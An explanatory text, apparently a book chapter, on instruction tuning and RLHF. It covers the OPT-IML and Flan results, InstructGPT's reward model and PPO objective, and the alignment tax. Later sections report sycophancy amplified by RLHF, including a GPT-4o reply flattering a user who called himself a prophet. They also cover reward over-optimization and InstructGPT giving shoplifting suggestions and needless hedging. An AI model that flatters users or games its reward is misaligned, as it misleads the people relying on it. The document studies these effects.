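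The second was to add up to five solved examples to some of the training prompts, so that the model would practise learning from examples. The five-shot average fell from 56.0 to between 51.6 and 55.0, depending on the version, because the models had overfitted to the three line breaks that separated the examples in every training prompt. When the test prompts used two line breaks instead, all the models trained with examples beat the one trained without them. Iyer and colleagues suggested varying the separator during training but didn't test this.

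### OPT-IML compared with OPT

They then tuned the final models, with 30 and 175 billion parameters, and compared them with untuned OPT on several sets of tasks. The table gives average scores.

| Test | OPT 30B | OPT-IML 30B | OPT 175B | OPT-IML 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 standard tasks, zero-shot | 59.2 | 66.3 | 61.4 | 68.2 |
| 14 standard tasks, 32-shot | 60.5 | 64.4 | 69.9 | 70.3 |
| 15 FLAN tasks, zero-shot | 39.2 | 60.9 | 40.6 | 65.7 |
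| 15 FLAN tasks, five-shot | 43.1 | 58.3 | 45.8 | 65.6 |
| 12 PromptSource tasks, zero-shot | 44.9 | 48.3 | 46.5 | 53.2 |
| 3 Super-NaturalInstructions categories, zero-shot | 32.3 | 47.9 | 33.3 | 51.5 |

Tuning added about 7 points on the standard tasks and more than 20 on the FLAN tasks, even though the two sets overlap. Much of the difference comes from the prompts. For each standard task, Iyer and colleagues used one prompt, which earlier researchers had refined to maximize base models' performance. For the FLAN tasks, they averaged scores over seven to ten templates, including poor ones. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, untuned OPT 175B scored 67.0% with the refined prompt and 39.4% with the FLAN templates, so it evidently could answer many questions that it got wrong when the wording changed. Iyer and colleagues conclude that one benefit of tuning is that models become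 more robust to wording and need less prompt engineering.

That can't be the whole benefit, since OPT-IML 175B scored 80.5% on ARC-Easy with the FLAN templates, 13.5 points higher than OPT with its refined prompt. The tuning data included other science questions, and the templates may also suit a tuned model better.

The 32-shot results are further evidence that instruction tuning elicits abilities the base model already has. Untuned OPT 175B scored 69.9 with 32 examples in the prompt, slightly more than OPT-IML 175B scored without examples (68.2). At 30 billion parameters, untuned OPT scored 60.5 with examples and OPT-IML scored 66.3 without them, but almost the whole gap comes from one inference dataset, CB, on which untuned OPT scored 5.7%, far below chance. Without CB, the averages are 64.7 and 65.1. On these tasks, prompting the base model with examples helped it about as much as tuning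 it on 1,500 tasks.

Spider, which asks for SQL database queries, is a better candidate for a task that tuning taught the model. OPT 175B scored 50.5 with five examples, and OPT-IML, which had trained on Spider, scored 84.0. Tuning also lowered some scores. On MultiWoZ, which tests how well a model tracks what a customer has asked for, the five-shot score fell from 79.9 to 59.0.

Whether tuning can substitute for size depends partly on the prompt. Iyer and colleagues point out that the tuned 30-billion-parameter model beat the untuned 175-billion-parameter one by 20 points on the FLAN tasks. On the standard tasks with 32 examples in the prompt, the larger untuned model was ahead by 5.5 points.

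### Flan-PaLM and Flan-T5

Google instruction-tuned PaLM, a base model with up to 540 billion parameters, and T5, the encoder-decoder model on which T0 was built. The tuning data, the Flan 2022 collection, combined the original FLAN datasets with PromptSource, Super-NaturalInstructions and some reasoning, dialogue and programming tasks. Nine datasets had chain-of-thought answers. The largest model, Flan-PaLM 540B, beat PaLM by 9.4% on average, according to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024).

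Iyer and colleagues collected results for these models on two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level, and random guessing would get about 25% right. BIG-Bench Hard has 23 tasks on which PaLM had done worse than human raters. For a fairer comparison, they tuned another version of their model, OPT-IML-Max, on all 1,991 tasks. The prompts contained five examples for MMLU and three for BIG-Bench Hard.

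| Base model | MMLU before tuning | MMLU after | BIG-Bench Hard before tuning | BIG-Bench Hard after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 26.1 | 43.2 | 28.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT 175B | 34.2 | 47.1 | 30.2 | 35.7 |
| T5 11B | 25.9 | 54.9 | 29.5 | 45.3 |
| PaLM 62B | 55.1 | 59.6 | 37.4 | 47.5 |
| PaLM 540B | 71.3 | 73.5 | 49.1 | 57.9 |

On MMLU, the models with the lowest scores before tuning gained the most. PaLM 540B gained only 2.2 points, which is what we would expect if five examples in the prompt already brought out most of its knowledge. T5 rose from chance to 54.9%. A mixture of general language tasks probably didn't teach it that much law, medicine and physics. T5 probably already had much of the knowledge, but the few-shot test didn't bring it out because T5 was originally trained to fill in missing words. A base model's benchmark score can therefore be a very poor guide to what tuning will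 bring out. On BIG-Bench Hard, PaLM 540B still gained 8.8 points, so tuning improved its performance on these harder tasks beyond what three examples in the prompt had achieved.

### A 3-billion-parameter model against OPT-IML-Max

In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) studied which parts of the Flan recipe mattered. They tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5 on several instruction-tuning collections and compared the results with those Iyer and colleagues reported for OPT-IML-Max.

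| Model and tuning data | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 3B, Super-NaturalInstructions | 35.6 | 31.1 | 15.6 |
| T5 3B, FLAN (2021) | 41.4 | 34.8 | 28.3 |
| T5 3B, PromptSource | 46.1 | 34.1 | 30.8 |
| T5 3B, Flan 2022 | 50.3 | 52.4 | 39.3 |
| OPT-IML-Max 175B | 49.1 | 47.1 | 35.7 |

The Flan 2022 model, a tuned T5, beat OPT-IML-Max, which is 58 times its size. A better base model can't be the only reason, because the same T5 lost to OPT-IML-Max on every measure here when Longpre and colleagues tuned it on the older collections. With the base model fixed, the choice of data and methods changed the few-shot MMLU score by more than 21 points.

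The base model matters too. *How Far Can Camels Go?* compares four base models of about 7 billion parameters, each tuned on the same mixture of human-written and GPT-generated examples.

| Base model | Pretraining tokens | MMLU after tuning | GSM8K after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 32.6 | 13.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 34.8 | 16.0 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 44.8 | 25.0 |
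| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 trillion | 49.2 | 37.0 |

Changing only the base model made a difference of almost 17 points on MMLU, with OPT scoring lowest. These ranges depend on which datasets and base models the researchers chose, so they don't establish whether one factor matters more in general. But either factor alone could account for the 5-point gap between Flan-T5 3B and OPT-IML-Max.

Longpre and colleagues estimate that about 94% of the tasks in OPT-IML are also in Flan 2022, so they suspect that the templates and the mixture of prompt types, rather than the tasks, explain the difference in results. The cleanest test would have been to tune T5 on Meta's data, but Meta had not released its processed collection.

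### Effects of the Flan methods

Longpre and colleagues measured what each method contributed by removing one method at a time and retraining the 3-billion-parameter model. The last two columns show averages over five reasoning datasets with chain-of-thought prompts.

| Version | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | Chain-of-thought tasks, zero-shot | Chain-of-thought tasks, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
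| Full recipe | 50.3 | 52.4 | 35.8 | 34.1 |
| Without chain-of-thought data | 47.5 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 24.6 |
| Without few-shot prompts | 47.3 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 28.6 |
| Without balanced sources | 45.4 | 45.8 | 32.3 | 30.5 |
| Without inverted tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 | 32.2 | 23.5 |

The Flan 2022 data included few-shot prompts, with two, three or five solved examples each. Removing them hurt few-shot performance, as expected, but also lowered zero-shot MMLU by 3 points. In a separate experiment, making just 5% of the training prompts few-shot improved zero-shot results considerably. Longpre and colleagues had expected a trade-off, but concluded that mixing prompt types improves performance in every setting. However, their table shows that the model trained without few-shot prompts did better on zero-shot chain-of-thought tasks.

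Solved examples in the training prompts helped Flan-T5 but seemed to harm OPT-IML. The separators probably explain much of this difference. Iyer and colleagues used the same separator throughout, while the Flan templates varied the separators, the spacing, the position of the instruction and the format of the answer options. A model trained on such varied prompts has less opportunity to rely on a particular run of line breaks. Iyer and colleagues report that their models trained with solved examples scored 2–3% higher on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, so leaving the examples out explains part of the gap.

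Inverted tasks, such as writing a question to fit a given answer, made the largest difference to zero-shot MMLU. Longpre and colleagues list input inversion among OPT-IML's methods, but Iyer and colleagues write that they checked the FLAN and PromptSource templates by hand and removed those that inverted the task, because they blur the categories needed for held-out tests. If inversion would have helped OPT as much as it helped T5 (9 to 11 points on MMLU), removing these templates could by itself explain OPT-IML-Max's deficit, but nobody seems to have tested this.

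Chain-of-thought data had the most specific effect. In another experiment, which weighted all sources equally, removing this data lowered the chain-of-thought score from 41.4 to 29.1, while removing any other source lowered it by less than 3 points. The MMLU score changed by less than 3 points whichever source was removed. Written-out reasoning seems to depend on having examples of it in the mixture, while performance on broad knowledge tests seems to depend on the mixture as a whole.

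Longpre and colleagues also varied the number of tasks, from 8 to all of them, on five sizes of T5. Performance on tasks in the training data peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though larger models declined less. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks, and only the smallest model peaked before all the tasks were included. They caution that adding tasks beyond 1,800 may help little without attention to diversity and quality.

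An instruction-tuned model was also a better starting point for further training. When Longpre and colleagues tuned T5 and Flan-T5 on single tasks, Flan-T5 improved faster and ended up at least as accurate. On some tasks with little training data, Flan-T5 did better without further tuning than T5 did after tuning on the task.

### Why OPT-IML trailed

Iyer and colleagues list several reasons why their models fell behind on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. OPT's pretraining data had a different composition and fewer unique tokens, with 180 billion compared with 800 billion for PaLM and 1 trillion for T5. Encoder-decoder models such as T5 may respond better to fine-tuning than decoder-only models of similar size. Some of the OpenAI models that beat OPT-IML had also been trained on human feedback. Iyer and colleagues conclude that the gap is hard to explain because the models differ in so many ways.

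A year later, Lin considered the amount of pretraining data the most likely main cause and called the OPT models "severely under-trained". A rough comparison with PaLM 62B supports this. Pretraining compute is approximately proportional to parameters times tokens. OPT 175B processed about 300 billion tokens, counting repeats, and PaLM 62B about 800 billion, so the smaller model took almost the same compute. Yet PaLM 62B scored 55.1% on MMLU before any instruction tuning, and OPT 175B reached only 47.1% after it. Differences in text quality may also have contributed to the gap.

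OPT and PaLM are both decoder-only, so architecture can't explain why OPT-IML trailed Flan-PaLM, but an encoder-decoder architecture may have helped Flan-T5. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, trained both kinds of model on the same 1.6 trillion tokens, at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters, and tuned them on FLAN data. The decoder-only models made better use of compute in pretraining, but after instruction tuning the encoder-decoder models matched them and sometimes did better. This fits T5's jump on MMLU, and suggests that comparing only base models can be unfair to encoder-decoder designs.

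### Benchmark tasks and ordinary requests

Both projects measured success mainly with the kind of tasks they trained on, which have short, checkable answers. *How Far Can Camels Go?* also tests models on more open-ended requests. Of the single datasets tried, a sample of Flan 2022 gave LLaMA 13B its best MMLU score, 50.6%. But on open-ended requests, GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answers to those of an OpenAI model only 3.2% of the time. When LLaMA 13B was instead tuned on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, GPT-4 preferred its answers 70.5% of the time, and its MMLU score was almost as high, at 49.3%.

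Part of that difference comes from the judge. Across the tuned models, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in the answers, and the target answers in the Flan data are very short. Still, a model that has learned to reply in a few words is little use to someone who wants help planning a trip. Lin gives trip planning as one example of a task that training only on conventional language datasets doesn't prepare a model for.

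## InstructGPT and training on human preferences

OpenAI built InstructGPT around ordinary requests that its customers had typed into early versions of the model on the Playground, a web page for trying out models. About 46% asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, and another 11% asked for ideas. Most requests like these have no single correct answer that a program could check. So Ouyang and colleagues hired people to compare responses, and trained GPT-3 to write the kind these people preferred.

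Researchers had already used this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train simulated robots and to improve summaries. InstructGPT applied it to almost anything a customer might ask for. Lambert calls the resulting recipe the foundation of modern RLHF.

### Prompts and labelers

About 40 contractors, whom the paper calls labelers, wrote and judged responses. OpenAI found them through Upwork and Scale AI and chose those who did well on a screening test. The test measured, among other things, how well they recognized sensitive content and how often their rankings matched the researchers'. The project used three sets of training prompts.

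| Purpose | Prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | Labelers 11,295, customers 1,430 | A response for the model to imitate |
| Reward model | 33,207 | Labelers 6,623, customers 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Customers | Nothing |

Labelers had to write most of the prompts for the first set because customers rarely sent instructions to plain GPT-3, which didn't follow them well. The 12,725 prompts contain fewer than 12,725 distinct tasks because labelers sometimes wrote one instruction with several solved examples, and the researchers turned it into several prompts by changing which examples appeared. The responses were short, with a median of 18 tokens for labeler-written prompts.

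Supervised fine-tuning on these demonstrations used the next-token loss and made 16 passes through the data. The model was overfitting after the first pass, as measured by its loss on new demonstrations, but further passes produced responses that people liked better. Loss on new demonstrations is therefore an unreliable guide to what people prefer, which is a good reason to measure preference directly.

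### The reward model

A reward model takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters by replacing the final layer, which normally produces token probabilities, with one that produces a score. They used this reward model to train InstructGPT at every size, including 175 billion parameters, because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

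Labelers never gave the reward model a target score to imitate. It had to infer scores from comparisons, using a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. As Lambert explains, this assumes that each response has a hidden strength $e^{r}$, and that a judge picks one response over another with a probability equal to its share of their combined strength:

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

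Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{r_1}$ gives the second. The function $\sigma$ turns any difference in score into a probability. The loss for one comparison is $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the score of the response the labeler preferred and $r_l$ is the score of the other.

| Score difference | Predicted chance that the labeler prefers the higher-scoring response | Loss if the labeler does | Loss if the labeler doesn't |
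|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The loss is much larger for a confident mistake than for an uncertain one, so the reward model learns to give similar scores to responses when people disagree about which is better. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

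Labelers ranked *K* responses to a prompt at once, because this was faster than judging separate pairs. A ranking of four responses, A to D, settles six comparisons: A with B, C and D, B with C and D, and C with D. In general there are $\binom{K}{2}=K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, which gives 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The full loss averages over them:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

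These comparisons overlap heavily. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking implies that A beats C. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, since each response could appear in up to eight separate updates. They fixed this by putting all the comparisons for a prompt into the same update. This also saved computation, because the model had to process each response only once.

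Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To test whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by labelers in the group left out. Both figures are close to the rate at which labelers agreed with one another. There is still some room for improvement, since a model that always predicted the majority choice would be right about 73% of the time if the disagreements were concentrated in close calls, and up to 84% if they were spread evenly.

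### The reinforcement learning objective

In the last stage, the model received a customer's prompt and wrote a response, and the reward model scored it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusted the weights in small steps to make high-scoring responses more likely. The model wrote about 256,000 responses in total, or roughly eight per prompt. Training maximized

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big]$$

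where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is a frozen copy of the supervised model from which it started.

The reward, $r(x,y)$, applies to the whole response. The model produces its own attempts, including bad ones, and training changes how often it produces each kind. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, this doesn't require anyone to write a good answer to the prompt beforehand.

The term with $\beta$ is a penalty for moving away from the supervised model. Its average is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If training makes a response 100 times as likely as it was under the supervised model, the penalty is about 0.09, because the logarithm of 100 is 4.6 and $\beta$ was 0.02. The penalty reaches a whole point of reward only when the response becomes $e^{50}$ times as likely, which over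 100 tokens is an average factor of 1.65 per token.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a substitute for human judgement. It was trained on responses that resemble the supervised model's, so its scores are less reliable on very different text. Without a penalty, training may find responses that score well without being better. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and rare tokens that a model repeats because they happen to raise the score. Human ratings of InstructGPT were best when the penalty weight $\beta$ was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2.

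The last term is the ordinary pretraining objective, which rewards the model for predicting text from GPT-3's pretraining data. Its weight, $\gamma$, was 27.8, and the model processed eight pretraining examples for every response it wrote. This doubled the training time. Ouyang and colleagues added the term after early versions got worse at some standard tasks. They also trained models without it, and "InstructGPT" normally means the version with it.

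### Results on customers' requests

In the main test, labelers compared responses to prompts from customers not represented in the training data. Plain GPT-3 did worst. GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt did better, the supervised model better still, and the models trained with reinforcement learning did best. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to few-shot GPT-3 71% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

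This design favours InstructGPT because customers had written the test prompts for an instruction-following model, and some of the labelers who judged the responses had produced the training data. The researchers also compared the models on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results were much the same, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before. New labelers who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. But the new labelers came from the same two companies, so their preferences are weak evidence of how other groups of people would judge the responses.

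Labelers also marked whether responses to "closed-domain" requests, such as summarizing an article, made things up. These responses should contain only information from the prompt. GPT-3 added made-up content in 41% of them and InstructGPT in 21%. These rates are averages over the three model sizes, according to the conference version of the paper by Ouyang and colleagues.

Results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, are less clear. On an automatic measure, 69% of the largest InstructGPT's answers were both true and informative, compared with 25% for the largest GPT-3. But human raters found only a small improvement, and two of TruthfulQA's creators pointed out that the automatic measure exaggerated the gains, according to the paper's acknowledgements. The preprint's introduction says that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often"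 as GPT-3, but the conference version says only "more often".

The toxicity tests illustrate how the training changed the models. Each model completed sentences with different instructions, and an automatic classifier scored how toxic the completions were.

| Instruction | GPT-3 175B | InstructGPT 175B |
|---|---|---|
| Be polite and respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

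InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when prompted to be respectful, and more toxic when prompted to be disrespectful. So the training mainly made the model follow the prompt. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 continued with more questions, such as how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT offered suggestions. The instructions to labelers put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training but below them in the final evaluations, so the evaluations did not measure quite what the model was trained to do.

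OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for its customers in January 2022. The deployed versions used the same human feedback but a slightly different training method, so these results are for models closely related to the deployed ones, not identical to them.

### GPT-3 tuned on FLAN and T0 data

InstructGPT's data was very different from the converted datasets behind FLAN and T0. To compare them on the same base model, Ouyang and colleagues tuned separate copies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0. More data would probably not have helped, since the reward model's scores for the FLAN version levelled off after about 400,000 examples. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's responses to the FLAN version's 78% of the time and to the T0 version's 79%.

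The researchers suggest two reasons. First, public datasets mostly contain tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, they argue that such datasets can't easily match the variety of real users' inputs.

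These two win rates don't isolate the effect of the data, because InstructGPT was also trained with reinforcement learning. The supervised model is a better comparison because it learned only from demonstrations. On a scale of 1 to 7, labelers rated the FLAN and T0 versions below the supervised model and about level with few-shot GPT-3. On these requests, then, training on about 13,000 relevant demonstrations improved ratings more than training on a million examples of conventional language tasks, which helped no more than a well-chosen prompt.

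The supervised model did have one advantage unrelated to the quality of its data, because some of its training prompts came from the same customers' page as the test prompts, and people from the same group wrote its demonstrations and judged the results. A test made up of classification tasks might well have favoured FLAN. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that a model meant to follow the widest range of instructions should train on both kinds of data, and many later developers did so.

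### The alignment tax

Training a model to behave as people want can make it worse at something else, a loss researchers call the *alignment tax*. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the model's score on a set of general tests before such training minus its score afterward. Ouyang and colleagues measured the tax by running GPT-3 and InstructGPT on public datasets. Each cell below gives a 175-billion-parameter model's zero-shot score followed by its few-shot score.

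| Test | GPT-3 | InstructGPT without the pretraining term | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 / 69.8 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 27.5 / 35.3 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 / 39.9 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 78.1 / 79.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |

Without the pretraining term, every score in the table fell, by as much as 21 points. With few-shot prompts, adding the term recovered the whole loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. The term helped less with zero-shot prompts, recovering only about 15% of the loss on DROP.

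The difference on DROP suggests that InstructGPT could still do much of the task but didn't answer in the expected form. SQuADv2 and DROP score answers by the words they share with a short reference answer. For example, one DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the reference is "25 to 44". If a model replies, "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44," its answer contains all three reference words, but they make up only a quarter of the reply, so a simple overlap score is 40 out of 100. Solved examples in the prompt show the model that it should give a short answer, which could explain why InstructGPT came within 2 points of GPT-3 when the prompt included them.

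Some of the alignment tax may have been a real loss of ability, since the form of the answers probably doesn't explain all of it. Without the pretraining term, translation scores stayed 13 points below GPT-3's even with 15 examples in the prompt. HellaSwag scores fell by 3 to 4 points, although the task only requires choosing among given endings, so a model can't lose points by writing too much.

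A stronger KL penalty also keeps the model near its starting point, but it didn't eliminate the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP, even with $\beta$ at 100 times its usual value, and it reduced the reward considerably. The researchers tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model without the pretraining term, using GPT-3 itself as the reference for the penalty. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, so it doesn't directly restrict the model's predictions on other text, such as an encyclopedia passage followed by questions. The pretraining term does, because it makes the model keep predicting a broad sample of text.

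Mixing in pretraining text had drawbacks besides the longer training time. When the TruthfulQA prompt included an instruction to answer only if certain, the largest model gave true and informative answers 59% of the time if trained without the added text and 32% if trained with it, although the automatic measure used is unreliable. Ouyang and colleagues warn that pretraining text can bring back undesirable behaviour that it contains, and suggest filtering it.

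The alignment tax can still occur in recent models. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, on a public set of human preferences about helpfulness. The model's alignment score rose from 61.6 to 65.4, but its average on five general benchmarks fell from 76.9 to 71.5. The largest losses were on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions (80.6 to 70.7), and on GSM8K's mathematics problems (84.9 to 76.3). Training on a random subset of the data achieved 84% of the alignment gain with 39% of the loss, so much of the tax in this case came from additional data that improved alignment only slightly.

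The alignment tax can also vary widely between tasks, which an average hides. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on tasks involving financial filings, combining continued training on good answers with a form of direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Performance hardly changed on extracting information, but fell by 3.5 points on producing structured data and by 30 on a routing task. Much of the loss on the routing task appeared during a limited phase of training when the model temporarily broke the required output format. The study covers one small model and a narrow set of tasks, but it supports the suspicion that part of the tax comes from format.

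*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites further evidence that base models can outperform their tuned versions on reasoning benchmarks, and that tuning can also reduce the variety of a model's outputs. The size of the tax depends on the base model, the training and the tests. In InstructGPT's results, it also varied with how the model was prompted.

### What InstructGPT suggests about elicitation

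OpenAI described InstructGPT's training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, and the comparison with few-shot GPT-3 gives this some support. The few-shot prompt came from a competition in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, with the winner decided by reward model scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, InstructGPT's 85% win rate over plain GPT-3 corresponds to a score difference of 1.73, and its 71% win rate over few-shot GPT-3 to a difference of 0.90. By this measure, an hour's work on a prompt improved GPT-3 about half as much as the training did.

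The other half could still be elicitation, since a better prompt might have closed more of the gap. It could also reflect labeler preferences that a few examples don't convey, such as how much detail they liked or when they wanted the model to admit uncertainty. A model can learn these preferences without gaining any new knowledge or skill.

Labelers' preference for the smallest InstructGPT's responses over those of the largest GPT-3 is further evidence that they were judging something other than underlying ability. With few-shot prompts, the smallest InstructGPT scored 55.9% on HellaSwag, against 79.1% for the largest GPT-3. It scored 23.9 against 35.3 on DROP, and 27.7 against 39.9 on French translation. The larger model could do more but often didn't do what the prompt asked, and following the prompt mattered more on customers' requests.

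Ouyang and colleagues also found that InstructGPT followed instructions in areas that its tuning data barely covered. Over 96% of this data was in English, and little of it concerned code. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments in French. InstructGPT could also explain what a piece of code did, though not always quite correctly. GPT-3 could do such tasks too, but needed more careful prompting.

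The natural interpretation is that InstructGPT learned to treat a prompt as a request, mostly from English examples, and that its ability to handle French and code came from pretraining. A failure in Swedish fits this interpretation. Given the same request for a frog story in Swedish, GPT-3 continued in Swedish without writing a story, while InstructGPT wrote one mostly in English, sometimes using the Swedish word "groda" for the frog. InstructGPT could evidently interpret the Swedish request but had not learned to reply consistently in the user's language, which demonstrations almost entirely in English would not have taught well.

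These examples are only anecdotes, because the researchers didn't measure how often the behaviour occurred. The tuning data contained a few prompts in more than 20 other languages, so tuning included at least a little French and Swedish.

The small amount of human data is stronger evidence. Even if labelers had ranked nine responses to each of the 33,207 prompts, with ties allowed, the rankings would contain less than 100 kilobytes of information. The demonstrations added roughly half a million tokens of text. This is enough to teach a model which of its possible responses people want, but far too little to teach it French, programming and general knowledge. The argument is weaker for skills than for knowledge, because reinforcement learning can in principle build a new skill through practice, even with very limited feedback on each attempt. But InstructGPT wrote only about eight responses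 to each prompt during training, which left little room for such practice.

### The limits of labeler preference

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the preferences of a small group of people. Ouyang and colleagues describe the labelers as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35. The researchers wrote the labeling instructions and answered questions about difficult cases, so their own views also shaped the results. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, most of them admitted from a waiting list that began with the company's own employees.

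To save money, the researchers had most comparisons labeled by only one person each. Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so many of the rankings would have come out differently if someone else had made them. The data can't show whether a particular choice reflects a mistake, a personal taste or a real disagreement between groups. Averaging over these differences is reasonable when the question is which summary is clearer, but it is harder to defend for text that affects a minority, whose preferences the researchers suggest should sometimes count for more.

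Labelers also had to guess what the customer wanted, and could reward qualities that customers didn't need. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the size and weight of the cannonball. The researchers suspect that it learned to hedge because they had told labelers to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered several theories. The researchers attribute this to a lack of training prompts with false premises.

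A slight bias in the comparisons can lead the trained model to show that bias almost every time. Suppose that labelers choose the response that agrees with the user 55% of the time when two responses are otherwise equally good. An accurate reward model will then score the agreeing response 0.2 higher. With $\beta$ at 0.02, and ignoring the pretraining term, fully maximizing the training objective would multiply the odds of the agreeing response by $e^{10}$, or more than 20,000. Real training stops well short of this, but it pushes the model in the same direction.

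*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines this process for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Earlier studies had found that some forms of sycophancy grow stronger after RLHF, but most of the evidence was observational and didn't separate the possible causes. The paper traces the effect from biased comparisons to a biased reward and then to the trained model, and proposes a change to training that keeps agreement with the user from increasing. Lambert describes an extreme case from April 2025, after an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, in which a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet" and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

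More training against the same reward model can make such problems worse. Lambert uses the term *over-optimization* for cases where the reward keeps rising while the quality of the responses levels off and then declines. In an experiment he reports, Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of human comparisons in two and trained a reward model on each half. They used one reward model to train a language model and the other only to test it. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. Both reward models learned from the same kind of human judgement, so this test can detect flaws specific to one of them but not a bias that the labelers share. For tasks such as mathematics, developers can reward answers that a program has confirmed are correct instead of relying on labelers' impressions.

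## Instruction following with little or no instruction data

If InstructGPT's tuning mostly taught GPT-3 which responses people want, much less data might be enough. In an essay on where ChatGPT's abilities came from, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) similarly wrote that instruction tuning "does not inject new abilities into the model" but unlocks abilities already there. Their main evidence, like OpenAI's, was the small amount of tuning, which for Flan-PaLM took less than half a percent of the compute used for pretraining. They thought complex reasoning might have a different origin. The original GPT-3 and an early instruction-tuned version were poor at it, while later OpenAI models with more code in their training data did much better. Fu and colleagues suspected that the code was responsible but had only correlations to support this.

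In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned the general idea into a testable claim, the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (instruction tuning and RLHF) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people. A base model can continue a text as a forum quarrel, an exam paper or a news report. On this view, tuning only makes it consistently use the style of a helpful assistant.

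If the hypothesis is true, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a model. But success with a small set wouldn't prove the hypothesis, because a small set could be enough for everyday requests even if larger sets teach new skills.

### LIMA's 1,000 examples

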